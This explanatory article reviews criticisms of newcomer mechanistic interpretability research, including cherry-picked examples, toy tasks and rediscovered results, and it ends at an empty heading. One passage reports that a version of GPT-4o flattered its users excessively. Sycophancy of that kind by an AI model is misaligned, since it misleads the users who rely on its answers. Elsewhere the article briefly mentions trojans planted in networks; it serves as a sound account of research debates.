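# Rigor and Quality Concerns about Amateur Interpretability Research

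## How people without research posts came to publish interpretability work

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts. No programmer writes the rules the network ends up following, and a person can learn almost nothing about those rules by reading the raw weights. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the field's name to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image-recognition networks. In 2021 Olah and others moved on to language models, the kind of network behind chatbots.

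From 2022, many people without research posts began publishing interpretability work, much of it on forums and blogs. Critics have questioned its quality, and several of their objections apply equally to the professional work the newcomers imitated.

### Basic concepts

Suppose a language model receives the text "The capital of France is" and predicts "Paris" as the next word. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed once training ends. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is a single number that is high on some inputs and low or zero on others.

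A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents, such as "this text is about France". They usually look for it as a direction in the activations, which is a fixed way of combining many numbers into one score. If part of the network outputs (2, −1, 0.5) and the direction for France is (0.8, 0, 0.6), the score is 2 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.9. The arithmetic is the same for real models, which use lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers look for directions as well as neurons because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, a problem called polysemanticity.

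A circuit is a subset of the network's parts said to carry out a particular behaviour. A proposed circuit for the capitals example might contain one part that registers "France", another that carries this information to the end of the sentence, and a third that makes "Paris" more likely. The best-known real case concerns repetition. Given "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" using induction heads, which are a type of attention head, the component that moves information between positions in a text. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe induction heads as searching for an earlier "A" and working with other heads that attend to the token after it. A proposed circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces what the whole network does.

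One tool that recurs in this literature is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. To build one that detects whether a sentence is about France, a researcher would record the activations on a few hundred sentences, half of them about France, and train the classifier to distinguish the two halves. High accuracy on new sentences means that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it or acquired it in training. To check whether training produced it, careful researchers add a null control, in which they run the same analysis where there is nothing to find, for instance on a network with random weights.

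Activation patching tests whether a part of the network affects the output. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain it with the capitals of France and Italy. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Italy is", which it would normally complete with "Rome". The researcher replaces one activation in the second run with the corresponding one saved from the first. If the answer swings towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the country. The two sentences differ only in the country's name, so other features, such as the English grammar and the need for a city name to follow, stay constant.

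A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Nobody tells it which features to look for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of notes from the AI company that makes the Claude models, sets out the calculation in three steps:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖W_d,ᵢ‖

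Here x is the original list of activations and f is the much longer list of feature values. Wₑ, W_d and the two b terms are the SAE's weights, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second line rebuilds the activations from the features. Training minimises the loss. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises feature activity, so that most features stay at zero on any given input. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the balance between the two penalties.

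The choice of λ changes the result a good deal. In one set of runs on a small four-layer model, Anthropic's team trained SAEs with 131,072 features. With λ at 2, about 82 features were active at a time and the normalised reconstruction error was about 0.10. With λ at 10, about 9 were active and the error rose to 0.25. The team used the loss as a stand-in for quality, but noted that it had no gold-standard way to judge a set of features.

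An SAE also produces features without names. A person or another language model typically reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description, called the feature label. If those passages all mention Paris, the label might be "France". If the feature also responds, more weakly, to any European capital, that label is wrong, but reading only the top passages would not reveal the error. An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks right on the examples examined but fails on wider tests.

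### Why the subject was open to newcomers

Most research on large AI systems needs expensive computers to train the systems. Interpretability research can instead start from a model that someone else has trained and released for free. GPT-2 Small, a commonly studied language model that OpenAI released in 2019, runs on an ordinary laptop.

Neel Nanda, who later joined Google DeepMind, did more than most to encourage newcomers to take up this work. Nanda wrote *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) mainly for people new to the field and described the field as "full of low-hanging fruit". Nanda graded the problems from A to D by difficulty, and guessed that a beginner with some preparation could finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks and that a B problem would take at least several weeks. C problems were the size of a two- to three-month internship, and D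 problems were ambitious ideas that still needed planning. One problem was to work out how a one-layer model adds five-digit numbers. Another was to look for neurons that represent complex concepts using Neuroscope, a website Nanda built to show the text that most activates each neuron in several language models. Nanda also warned that good research is a difficult skill, especially hard to learn without a mentor.

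Nanda's free software library, TransformerLens, made it quick to run the basic operations on GPT-style models. Because the field's terms were scattered across many papers, Nanda also wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. In *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability*, a volunteer, Jay Bailey (2023), put all the problems on the list into one table so that people could find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. The organisers of a 2024 academic workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) named introductory materials, beginner-friendly coding tutorials and easy-to-use software as a significant contributor to the field's rapid growth.

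Costs do rise with model size. Anthropic's 2024 notes describe training SAEs on larger models as computationally intensive. Most individuals could not pay for that, but they could use SAEs that others had trained. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI announced a set covering every layer of Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights. By July 2024 Nanda had stopped recommending the 2022 list, partly because it did not cover SAEs, but free tools kept appearing. In August 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, used its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), to announce another "easy-to-use" engine for interpretability experiments.

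Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many people entering the field came from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models might threaten human existence and that understanding them better could reduce the danger. Charities linked to the effective altruism movement gave millions of dollars in grants, but paid posts were scarce. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, while its own team had 17 people. Publishing work was the most obvious way for someone who wanted one of those jobs to attract an employer's attention.

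### What "amateur" covers

Critics use the term "amateur interpretability research" for work by undergraduates and master's students, software engineers and scientists who are changing careers, participants in short training programmes, and independent researchers living on grants or savings. The word "amateur" fits some of them badly, because many receive stipends and work under professional supervision. MATS, a mentoring programme for people new to AI safety research, includes a ten-week research phase in which participants work on interpretability and other subjects. One participant in its summer 2024 round co-founded Decode Research, an organisation that builds interpretability tools.

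Authorship also makes it hard to separate amateurs from professionals. The 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, and one who gave MATS as an affiliation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a note by people in the company's fellowship programme on a new kind of SAE. A physicist with a doctorate and twenty papers may be a complete beginner at interpreting language models. "Newcomer" is a more exact term than "amateur" for people who publish interpretability work without a research post or earlier research training in the subject.

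### Where the work appeared

Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic interpretability researchers rarely published in academic venues or on arXiv, where most machine-learning researchers post their papers before review. They posted their work on blogs and on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two connected discussion sites whose readers take a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI. They also shared it in Discord and Slack groups or presented it at invitation-only workshops. As a result, academics who had studied language models for years often did not know that a second community was growing beside their own.

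People posted on forums partly because it was convenient. A post can go up within hours without a referee's approval, and other enthusiasts may answer the same day. Some members of the community also opposed wider publication because they feared that understanding models better would help people build stronger ones, so open interpretability research might speed up dangerous capabilities. Others proposed showing the riskiest findings to a few trusted colleagues first and publishing the rest freely. Little of the feared harm seems to have followed. A commenter on the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* noted that some developers had credited interpretability research for their ideas, but knew of no case where such an idea had improved the most advanced models.

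Informal publication predates the newcomers. Olah's founding series consisted of web posts, and Anthropic's team has published much of its research on its own website, which carries short notes on unfinished work alongside long papers. *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) asks readers to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts" at a lab meeting, and to expect less than they would from a mature paper. The April 2024 and June 2026 editions repeat the request word for word.

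The notes vary widely in how thoroughly their claims were checked. In one from April 2024, Jack Lindsey asked whether SAE features matter to the model or only look meaningful to people. Lindsey switched features off or doubled them, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Lindsey then compared the damage with that from random changes and, because random changes may fall where the model is insensitive, with a stricter baseline. The features had more influence than chance would predict, but Lindsey still called the result preliminary. In another note from the same edition, Olah and three colleagues proposed a new way to train SAEs, tried it briefly on a one-layer model, found the features about as good as the usual ones "at first glance", and left the question for others to take up. Experts read such a note as an invitation to follow up, but a beginner using it as a model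 for writing up research could easily copy its brevity without knowing which checks are missing.

### Growth since 2024

The forum post *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) announced the field's first academic workshop and invited software, negative results and explanatory pieces as well as ordinary papers. Anyone could attend the event in Vienna that July, whatever their research experience, and the organisers accepted 93 papers. A second workshop followed in 2025 at NeurIPS, another of the main machine-learning conferences. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, two organisers of the next workshop, reported in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the NeurIPS workshop drew more than 600 people.

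Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop rose faster still, from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, according to *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026). The three, who chaired the workshop's programme, also found that single-author papers grew from about 9 per cent of submissions in 2024 (roughly 13 papers) to 24 per cent in 2026 (roughly 200). These figures do not show how many authors were newcomers, since a professor can write alone and a student can join a large team. Arditi and colleagues think that AI tools, which can now run experiments and draft a manuscript, probably account for part of the rise, though they did not try to separate that effect from the growth of AI research in general.

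### The four complaints

Four complaints run through the criticism of this work.

- Selected examples. Authors show the cases in which their explanation works, or choose a task so simple that some tidy explanation is bound to fit. The ICML organisers themselves acknowledged the charge that the field focuses on "cherry-picked, toy tasks", and Sharkey and colleagues observe that researchers often treat hypotheses as conclusions.
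- Weak baselines. A baseline is a simpler method that a new method must beat to show that it adds something. If an SAE can detect text about France, a plain probe may detect it as well for a fraction of the effort. Sharkey and colleagues find fair comparisons of this sort uncommon.
- Unvalidated labels. An author reads a handful of passages, names a feature "France", and never tests whether the name predicts what the feature does on other text.
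- Rediscovered results. Newcomers present as new a method or finding that academic researchers on language had published years earlier. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected public remarks by such researchers, who complained that the newer community kept "reinventing" their tools.

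## The criticism that examples were selected and tasks were easy

The fullest statement of the complaint about selected examples was aimed at professionals. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who worked on interpretability, criticised mechanistic interpretability in AI safety in one part of a twelve-part series of forum posts. He argued that researchers built papers around selected examples and studied toy models doing toy tasks. He added that their methods needed too much expert labour to work on large networks, and that they had produced no tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives.

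Casper named well-known papers by Olah, Nanda, researchers at Anthropic and others, and argued that at least one of the criticisms applied to each paper. He wrote partly because large programmes were then bringing junior researchers into the field, and they would treat these papers as examples to follow. He also called the research valuable, and admitted that he had opened some of his own papers with the most flattering example.

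### Selected examples

Casper's main example was a set of images from *Feature Visualization* (2017) that show what a neuron in an image-recognition network responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made them by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Without further constraints, this process produces noisy patterns that activate the neuron but look like nothing recognisable, so researchers add rules that favour natural-looking images. One rule penalises fine-grained noise, and another requires the image to still activate the neuron when it is shifted or rotated slightly.

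The images on the cover of that article are easy to describe. Casper asked readers to compare them with random ones from OpenAI Microscope, a website that displays such images for many networks. His sample, from a deep layer of the Inception-v4 network, was much harder to describe. Casper, who often worked with these images, said the murky ones were typical.

Selection of this kind can mislead even when every picture is genuine. GoogLeNet, the network in the 2017 article, has roughly seven thousand units. Suppose the method gave meaningless pictures for nearly all of them, but one in a hundred happened to resemble something recognizable. An author would still have 70 good pictures, more than enough for a paper, and a reader who saw only those could not tell whether the method worked for 1 per cent of units or for 90. Circuits make the problem worse, because a network contains far more combinations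 of neurons than single neurons. Casper objected that a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues presented several circuits without correcting for the number of candidates, as statisticians do by demanding stronger evidence when there are more hypotheses. He also feared that if researchers compare methods by their best pictures, the field will eventually end up with methods that work well in their best cases but poorly on average.

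Olah and colleagues had disclosed the rest of their results. *Feature Visualization* has an appendix with images for every channel, labels one figure as hand-picked, and shows a polysemantic neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Casper's comparison was also uneven because his random images came from a different network. A fairer test would compare selected and random units within one network.

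In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran an experiment with human participants on GoogLeNet. They studied feature maps, which are groups of neurons that look for the same pattern at different places in an image. On a typical trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated one feature map and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs they thought would strongly activate the map. The reference images were synthetic ones made by the 2017 feature visualization method in some trials, and ordinary photographs from a standard collection, included as a simple baseline, in others.

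The synthetic images were informative, but the baseline, a search through existing photographs, was more informative and much simpler. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise. In the comparable condition the gap was wider, with 72 per cent correct for synthetic images and 91 per cent for photographs. Experts did no better than the others.

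One possible objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. A commenter on Casper's post defended synthetic images with an argument from the 2017 article. Photographs that excite a neuron may all contain something that merely accompanies what the neuron detects, and building an image from scratch can separate the two. Casper agreed that synthetic images could usefully supplement photographs, but still wanted evidence from measured tasks.

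Casper cited the study only for its comparison with photographs, but another of its results counts against him. Of the 45 feature maps in the first experiment, the researchers had picked 36 at random and nine because they looked easy to interpret. People did slightly better on the hand-picked maps, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that selection was a minor concern. With ten participants and nine hand-picked maps, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, this is the most direct test of the charge and gives it little support.

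The choice of inputs seems to matter more than the choice of units. Borowski's team tested people on pairs of photographs from the extremes, where one activated the feature map about as strongly as any photograph could and the other hardly activated it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with nine networks and more than 1,900 online participants. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. For every network, people again did better with photographs as references than with synthetic images, scoring about 80 per cent with photographs. For two of the networks, the researchers then made the test slightly harder by taking test photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs,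 and almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

People who had studied the inputs that activated a unit most strongly could recognise similar inputs, but understood little of what the unit did on inputs that activated it less. Anyone who names a neuron after reading its top examples may have the same gap in understanding, even if they did not cherry-pick the neuron.

### Tasks chosen because they are easy to explain

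Casper's second criticism was that researchers kept to small networks and simple behaviours, and did not say how they had chosen them. He suggested that some results might be p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives an impressive result.

Choosing which task to study can have the same effect as choosing which results to report. A researcher might look briefly at twenty behaviours of a language model, find nineteen too messy to explain, and publish a careful circuit for the twentieth. Even if every sentence in the paper is true, readers will tend to conclude that language models work through tidy circuits, when the researcher found one in only one of twenty cases. This can happen even without discarded experiments. A researcher with good intuition can pick a task that is likely to have a neat answer before running anything, and readers still won't learn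 from the paper how often neat answers occur.

Casper also thought that toy tasks removed the hardest part of the work. People use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to solve with an ordinary program. If a person can easily guess the program for a task, finding that program inside a network is weak evidence that the same methods would work on, say, a model that gives medical advice. He did not expect dangerous failures in advanced systems to have mechanisms simple enough for a person to guess.

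When Casper repeated this criticism later in 2023, a commenter argued that toy problems are open to more people, are less expensive to try, and let researchers study one difficulty at a time. The commenter added that they particularly suit new methods that do not yet justify a large budget, and that the field can drop any solution that fails on larger models. Casper replied with a link to his earlier arguments that toy problems had helped make the field unproductive. His position was milder than this exchange suggests. He had written in February that exploratory work should continue, but he wanted it to stop taking up most of the field's effort and wanted authors to say plainly when they were doing it.

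The two sides partly meant different things by "toy". A small network can still be hard to explain. For *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, assembled a set of models that had fewer than 1,500 weights and remained unexplained. A small network is a fair test if the person explaining it did not choose it because it was tidy.

### Expert labour and practical use

For a toy task, a researcher can guess the mechanism and then check the guess. In a large network the guessing is the hard part, and Casper complained that the field had left it to human experts. He wanted software that proposes explanations automatically, and called this the only kind of mechanistic work that the AI safety community should prioritise. A commenter argued that full automation was more than was needed, and that it would be enough for human labour to grow much more slowly than the network,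 for instance with the logarithm of its size. Each tenfold increase in size would then add the same amount of work, whereas a method that examines every part would need ten times as much.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a later example that supports Casper's worry. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, DeepMind researchers spent months of intensive work finding a group of components that seemed to handle one task. Those components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, so other parts of the model were probably involved too.

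Casper's fourth criticism was that interpretability should be held to the same standard of usefulness as existing ways to find faults in AI systems. He also found some of its successes less impressive than they first appeared. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that a network can acquire a skill purely by having weights removed. They deleted the weights that did not help with a task, and the remaining subnetwork could perform it. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task therefore does not prove that the whole network works that way.

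He thought all the papers he criticised made fairly compelling cases, and he did not claim that their explanations were false. He praised a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues for good tests in which they disabled parts of a circuit, and wrote that two other papers left little room for doubt about how their networks worked. But he complained that the researchers stopped at explanation when they could have gone on to find or fix a fault.

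In a May 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Casper gave three reasons for wanting more practical work. He said that powerful AI might arrive soon, and people would need tools to check it. He also thought there was too much basic research relative to practical work. Finally, he argued that applications show whether a field is making progress, whereas exploration can continue for years without anyone knowing whether it is. He conceded that engineers often benefit from theory, but said people had been making much the same promises about basic research since about 2017, without remarkable progress.

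A commenter on another critical forum post, *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, rejected the demand for foreseeable uses. The commenter wrote that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before understanding what it was, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical value. This is a good reason not to abandon a subject early, but it does not help anyone decide how many people should work on it, because the same argument applies to every branch of basic science. The commenter agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

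### A test that the solvers could not choose

Casper's remedy was to judge interpretability by tests with a measurable outcome. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper (2023) lists three kinds:

- Predict how a network will handle unusual inputs. A researcher might look for a trojan, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to make the network misbehave.
- Change what the network does by editing its weights.
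- Replace the network with a simpler program recovered from it.

In February 2023 he had set a challenge of the last kind. He invented two secret rules for labelling data, trained a small network on each, and published the networks so that anyone could try to recover the rules by studying the networks' internals. As far as he knew, a solution would be the AI safety community's first mechanistic explanation of a task that the researchers had not picked themselves. He and Nanda offered $1,500 in charity donations as prizes.

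Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, who described themselves as somewhat experienced researchers, solved the first challenge and largely solved the second. Each challenge took them about 24 hours of work, plus a few days of further tests and writing.

The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes and was right on 95.6 per cent of test images. Casper gave a hint in the form of one image, a handwritten "1". In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) report that one layer of the network contained 48 neurons that responded to images resembling this "1" and 31 that responded to images resembling its negative, with black and white swapped. The other 121 neurons in the layer did nothing useful. If either group responded strongly, the network put the image in class 1, and otherwise in class 0. They summarised the behaviour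 with a similarity score:

s = Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − ½)

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the new image and cᵢ is its brightness in the hint image, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Images with a very high or very low score belong to class 1, and those in a middle band belong to class 0. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2 per cent of images.

Casper's actual rule used the distance d = Σ|xᵢ − cᵢ|, with small and large distances in class 1 and medium ones in class 0. This is almost the same as a rule based on the score s. If every pixel of the hint image is pure black or pure white, then d = Σcᵢ − 2s, so a high score means a small distance and a low score means a large one.

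Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also checked that the network used these neurons. When they disabled the group that detected the "1", the network's performance fell to chance on images resembling a "1" and barely changed on images resembling the negative. Disabling the other group had the opposite effect. They then applied causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the output should not change, and in 93 to 94 per cent of cases it did not. Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. However, he regretted the hint because another person had used it to find the rule by playing with the network, without examining its internals.

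The second network was a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of the models behind chatbots. It received two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and answered 0 or 1. Casper's secret rule kept a running total, z, which started at zero:

- Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
- Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
- Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
- If y < 133 − x and z is now below −3, add 5.5.
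- Answer 1 if z is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

For x = 16 and y = 20, the first three steps give 3 − 2 − 5 = −4. The fourth raises the total to 1.5, so the answer is 1.

Nobody recovered this rule from the network. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had never learned it, and had mostly memorised the shapes that the answers form on a grid of x and y, filling the gaps between the examples it had seen. In their simplified account, the network computes two scores, a(x) + b(y) and c(x) + d(y), and answers 1 when both pass a threshold. The functions a, b, c and d are just lists of stored numbers. Under causal scrubbing, 94 per cent of the network's answers were correct, compared with 98.6 per cent for the intact network. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not consider the missing rule a failure, because their goal was to understand the network and they believed they mostly had.

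Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He suspected that years of work on selected tasks had encouraged a false belief that networks contain neat programs for researchers to find. If large networks also mostly fill gaps between examples, he expected little progress from trying to explain them thoroughly. Two tiny networks are not enough evidence to establish how common that is, and one of them is evidence against his suspicion, because it had a tidy mechanism although nobody had selected it for having one.

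*Thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2* (2023) then re-examined the second case. It was its author's first technical post on LessWrong, and reports about a month's work on a three-month grant. The author argued that the network did contain a coherent procedure. Each value of x gives a row of answers, and every row follows one of six patterns, such as all 1s, or 0s followed by 1s. The author identified simple operations that combine to produce these patterns, and found four of the layer's 1,024 neurons whose summed contributions matched the network's answers 98.7 per cent of the time. The previous solvers had not expected to find anything interesting in the network's eight attention heads, but the author found that one mattered more than the others for passing on y.

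The author had advantages over the first solvers, because Casper had already published the rule, and the author also picked the four neurons deliberately. The author discloses both facts in the post, along with its main weakness: "There's no solution manual for MI." Two different explanations of one small network both reproduced its answers well, so a high match could not show which was right. Casper praised the newcomer's work, said that it brought him closer to answering a question the first solution had left open, and offered another $500 to charity. He also stayed on good terms with the people he criticised, and he, Nanda and Heimersheim all co-wrote the 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues.

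### Findings that did not last

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further than Casper in May 2025. They argued that the field's exciting findings had repeatedly failed to last, and that its returns were "roughly nonexistent". Their five examples include the synthetic images of neurons and the Chinchilla study. A third is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision. The maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned. The fourth is a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different kinds when researchers used a different collection of text. The fifth is the sparse autoencoder, which did worse than a simple baseline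 at detecting harmful requests.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the goal itself is the problem. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that does the same. A summary must therefore leave out rare and awkward cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety. This is a strong argument against a complete explanation of a large model, but a much weaker one against a limited claim, such as that certain components copy a repeated word, which does not have to compress the whole model.

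Their list of failures is also selective. It doesn't count the findings that survived, and it omits induction heads. They favour representation engineering, a rival approach that Hendrycks helped develop, which studies patterns across many neurons at once.

That August, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts answered several sceptical positions in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), which recommends judging the field claim by claim instead of dismissing it whole. Potts argues that neural networks, as closed systems built by people, should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. Potts also lists practical gains. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. Some of the other examples count informal study of how models behave as interpretability,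 so they are weaker evidence that circuit analysis is useful.

Potts agreed with two of the critics' points, that the field should analyse problems that matter instead of choosing "only toy problems" and that it had no success story in AI safety. Potts's example was a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, analysis of the model's internals had played no part.

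### The missing scoreboard

In a forum post, Zach Furman argued that weak interpretability findings last so long because no single number measures whether someone has understood a network. Most machine-learning researchers work with public benchmarks, where a score such as the share of images a model identifies correctly quickly exposes bad ideas, so loose statistics and hasty experiments do little harm. Researchers who bring the same habits to interpretability, he argued, can fool themselves for a long time, and others then lose more time disproving the results.

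Furman gave an example from neuroscience, in which researchers applied the field's standard methods to the 6502, a simple computer chip that engineers fully understand. They disabled parts, recorded what each part responded to, and looked for patterns in the data. The analyses produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip works. Furman advised researchers to ask before publishing where they could be fooling themselves and what test would reveal it.

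A commenter who had helped build a benchmark for interpretability methods suggested using networks whose mechanism is known in advance. Furman welcomed the idea but saw a dilemma. Researchers who train a network in the usual way cannot be sure it learned the mechanism they expected, as Casper's transformer had shown, but a network with a mechanism forced on it may not resemble real ones.

Exercises with checkable answers can still show beginners when they are wrong. Alejandro Acelas designed three automatically scored challenges because much of the available training gave learners no clear sign of whether they had succeeded. The Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* followed a similar format in 2026, with a new small network to reverse-engineer each month except during a summer break. In one puzzle, the network counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten.

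Professional methods can now be compared on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark with a public leaderboard. It uses four tasks, two of them chosen because nobody had studied them before. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) turned it into an open competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Both score how well a method locates the parts of a model that matter for a task, a narrower question than whether someone's explanation of those parts is correct.

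## The criticism that earlier work was rediscovered

BlackboxNLP, the workshop that hosted the 2025 competition, has met since 2018. It grew out of an earlier group of researchers who were studying the internals of language models years before Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". In 2023, several of these researchers complained publicly that the newer community was repeating their work under new names.

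### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the older group to about 2016, when researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began publishing analyses of how neural networks handle grammar. The first BlackboxNLP workshop quickly became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, and in 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. By then these researchers had trained probes on many models, linked single neurons to sentiment and syntax, and argued at length about whether attention patterns explain what a model does.

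The newer group began in computer vision. At the time, many machine-learning researchers treated images as the core of their subject and language as an application. Saphra had found that papers citing the main computer vision conference outnumbered those citing any ACL conference by more than three to one at ICML 2020. When Olah's team turned to language models in 2021, the subject already had its own specialists. Many of the people who followed the team came through AI safety forums and had never met those specialists. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the circuits approach was new in vision, but they argue that its goals and methods in language continued an existing field.

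They also noticed that popular guides for beginners often start their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. They cite three such guides, two of them by or with Nanda. A beginner who relied on one of these guides would not learn about the first five years of the subject.

The collected complaints are mostly short posts on social media. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked in 2023 about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others as important, but regretted that it ignored about five years of work on the same topics, including direct precedents and better baselines. That paper was about representation engineering, which Hendrycks later recommended over mechanistic interpretability, so the complaint was not limited to people who studied circuits. Others wrote that particular findings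 were not new, or that people studying large language models did not engage with ACL research.

These posts show that experienced researchers were annoyed, but not how often the newer community repeated earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and they did not count missing citations in a sample of papers.

Casper made a similar case in February 2023, in another post in his forum series. He had often heard people in the AI safety community advise junior researchers to start projects right away rather than spend much time reading. He agreed that nothing replaces experience on projects, but thought this advice would leave the community insular and with blind spots. A 2022 survey of the wider field that he co-wrote had 21 subsections. Only one covered circuits, and the AI safety community had produced a significant part of the work in only four. His post then listed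 ideas that he thought the community had reinvented, reframed or renamed.

### Superposition and polysemanticity

Casper's longest example concerned polysemanticity and superposition, two terms that Olah's team had popularised. Superposition is a proposed cause of polysemanticity. If a network has more features to represent than neurons, it can store the features as overlapping directions, and each neuron then helps represent several features.

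In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described "entangled" representations, which mix several properties of the input across the same neurons. A large literature followed on how to train networks that keep those properties apart. Then Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, used the word "superposition" itself. They studied word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one for each word, that a program computes from the words that tend to appear nearby. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, but it has only one vector. They argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum:

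v(tie) ≈ α₁v(clothing) + α₂v(match) + α₃v(act)

Each vector on the right is the vector that one meaning would have if it were a separate word. In their mathematical model, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that meaning. If "tie" referred to clothing 60% of the time and to a drawn match 40% of the time, its vector would be 0.6 times the clothing vector plus 0.4 times the match vector.

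Arora and colleagues tested this by making artificial words with two known meanings. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one new token throughout the text, and compared the new token's vector with the predicted sum. With 1,000 pairs and a standard method called GloVe, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.91, where 1 means they point in the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, it fell to 0.77.

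The newer work studied neural networks' internal activity rather than word vectors. Olah's team, for example, described neurons in image networks. A word vector is an average over a whole body of text, so it always mixes every meaning of the word, whereas a network's activations change with each input and, on the superposition account, combine the features present in that input. In 2022 Anthropic researchers trained very small networks to find out when superposition occurs, which the study of word vectors had not shown.

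The charge is therefore fair for the vocabulary and the basic picture, but not for the later experiments. Casper found the 2022 paper's discussion of earlier work much more thorough than those in Olah's papers of 2017 and 2020, and he thought Olah's team had known about the entanglement research all along. His main objection was that two groups had worked on the same problem under different names and missed each other's methods. For example, Anthropic had proposed making the neurons in a layer compete so that each would have a clearer meaning. Casper pointed out that AlexNet, an image network from 2012, already used a form of competition between neurons.

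### Sparse autoencoders

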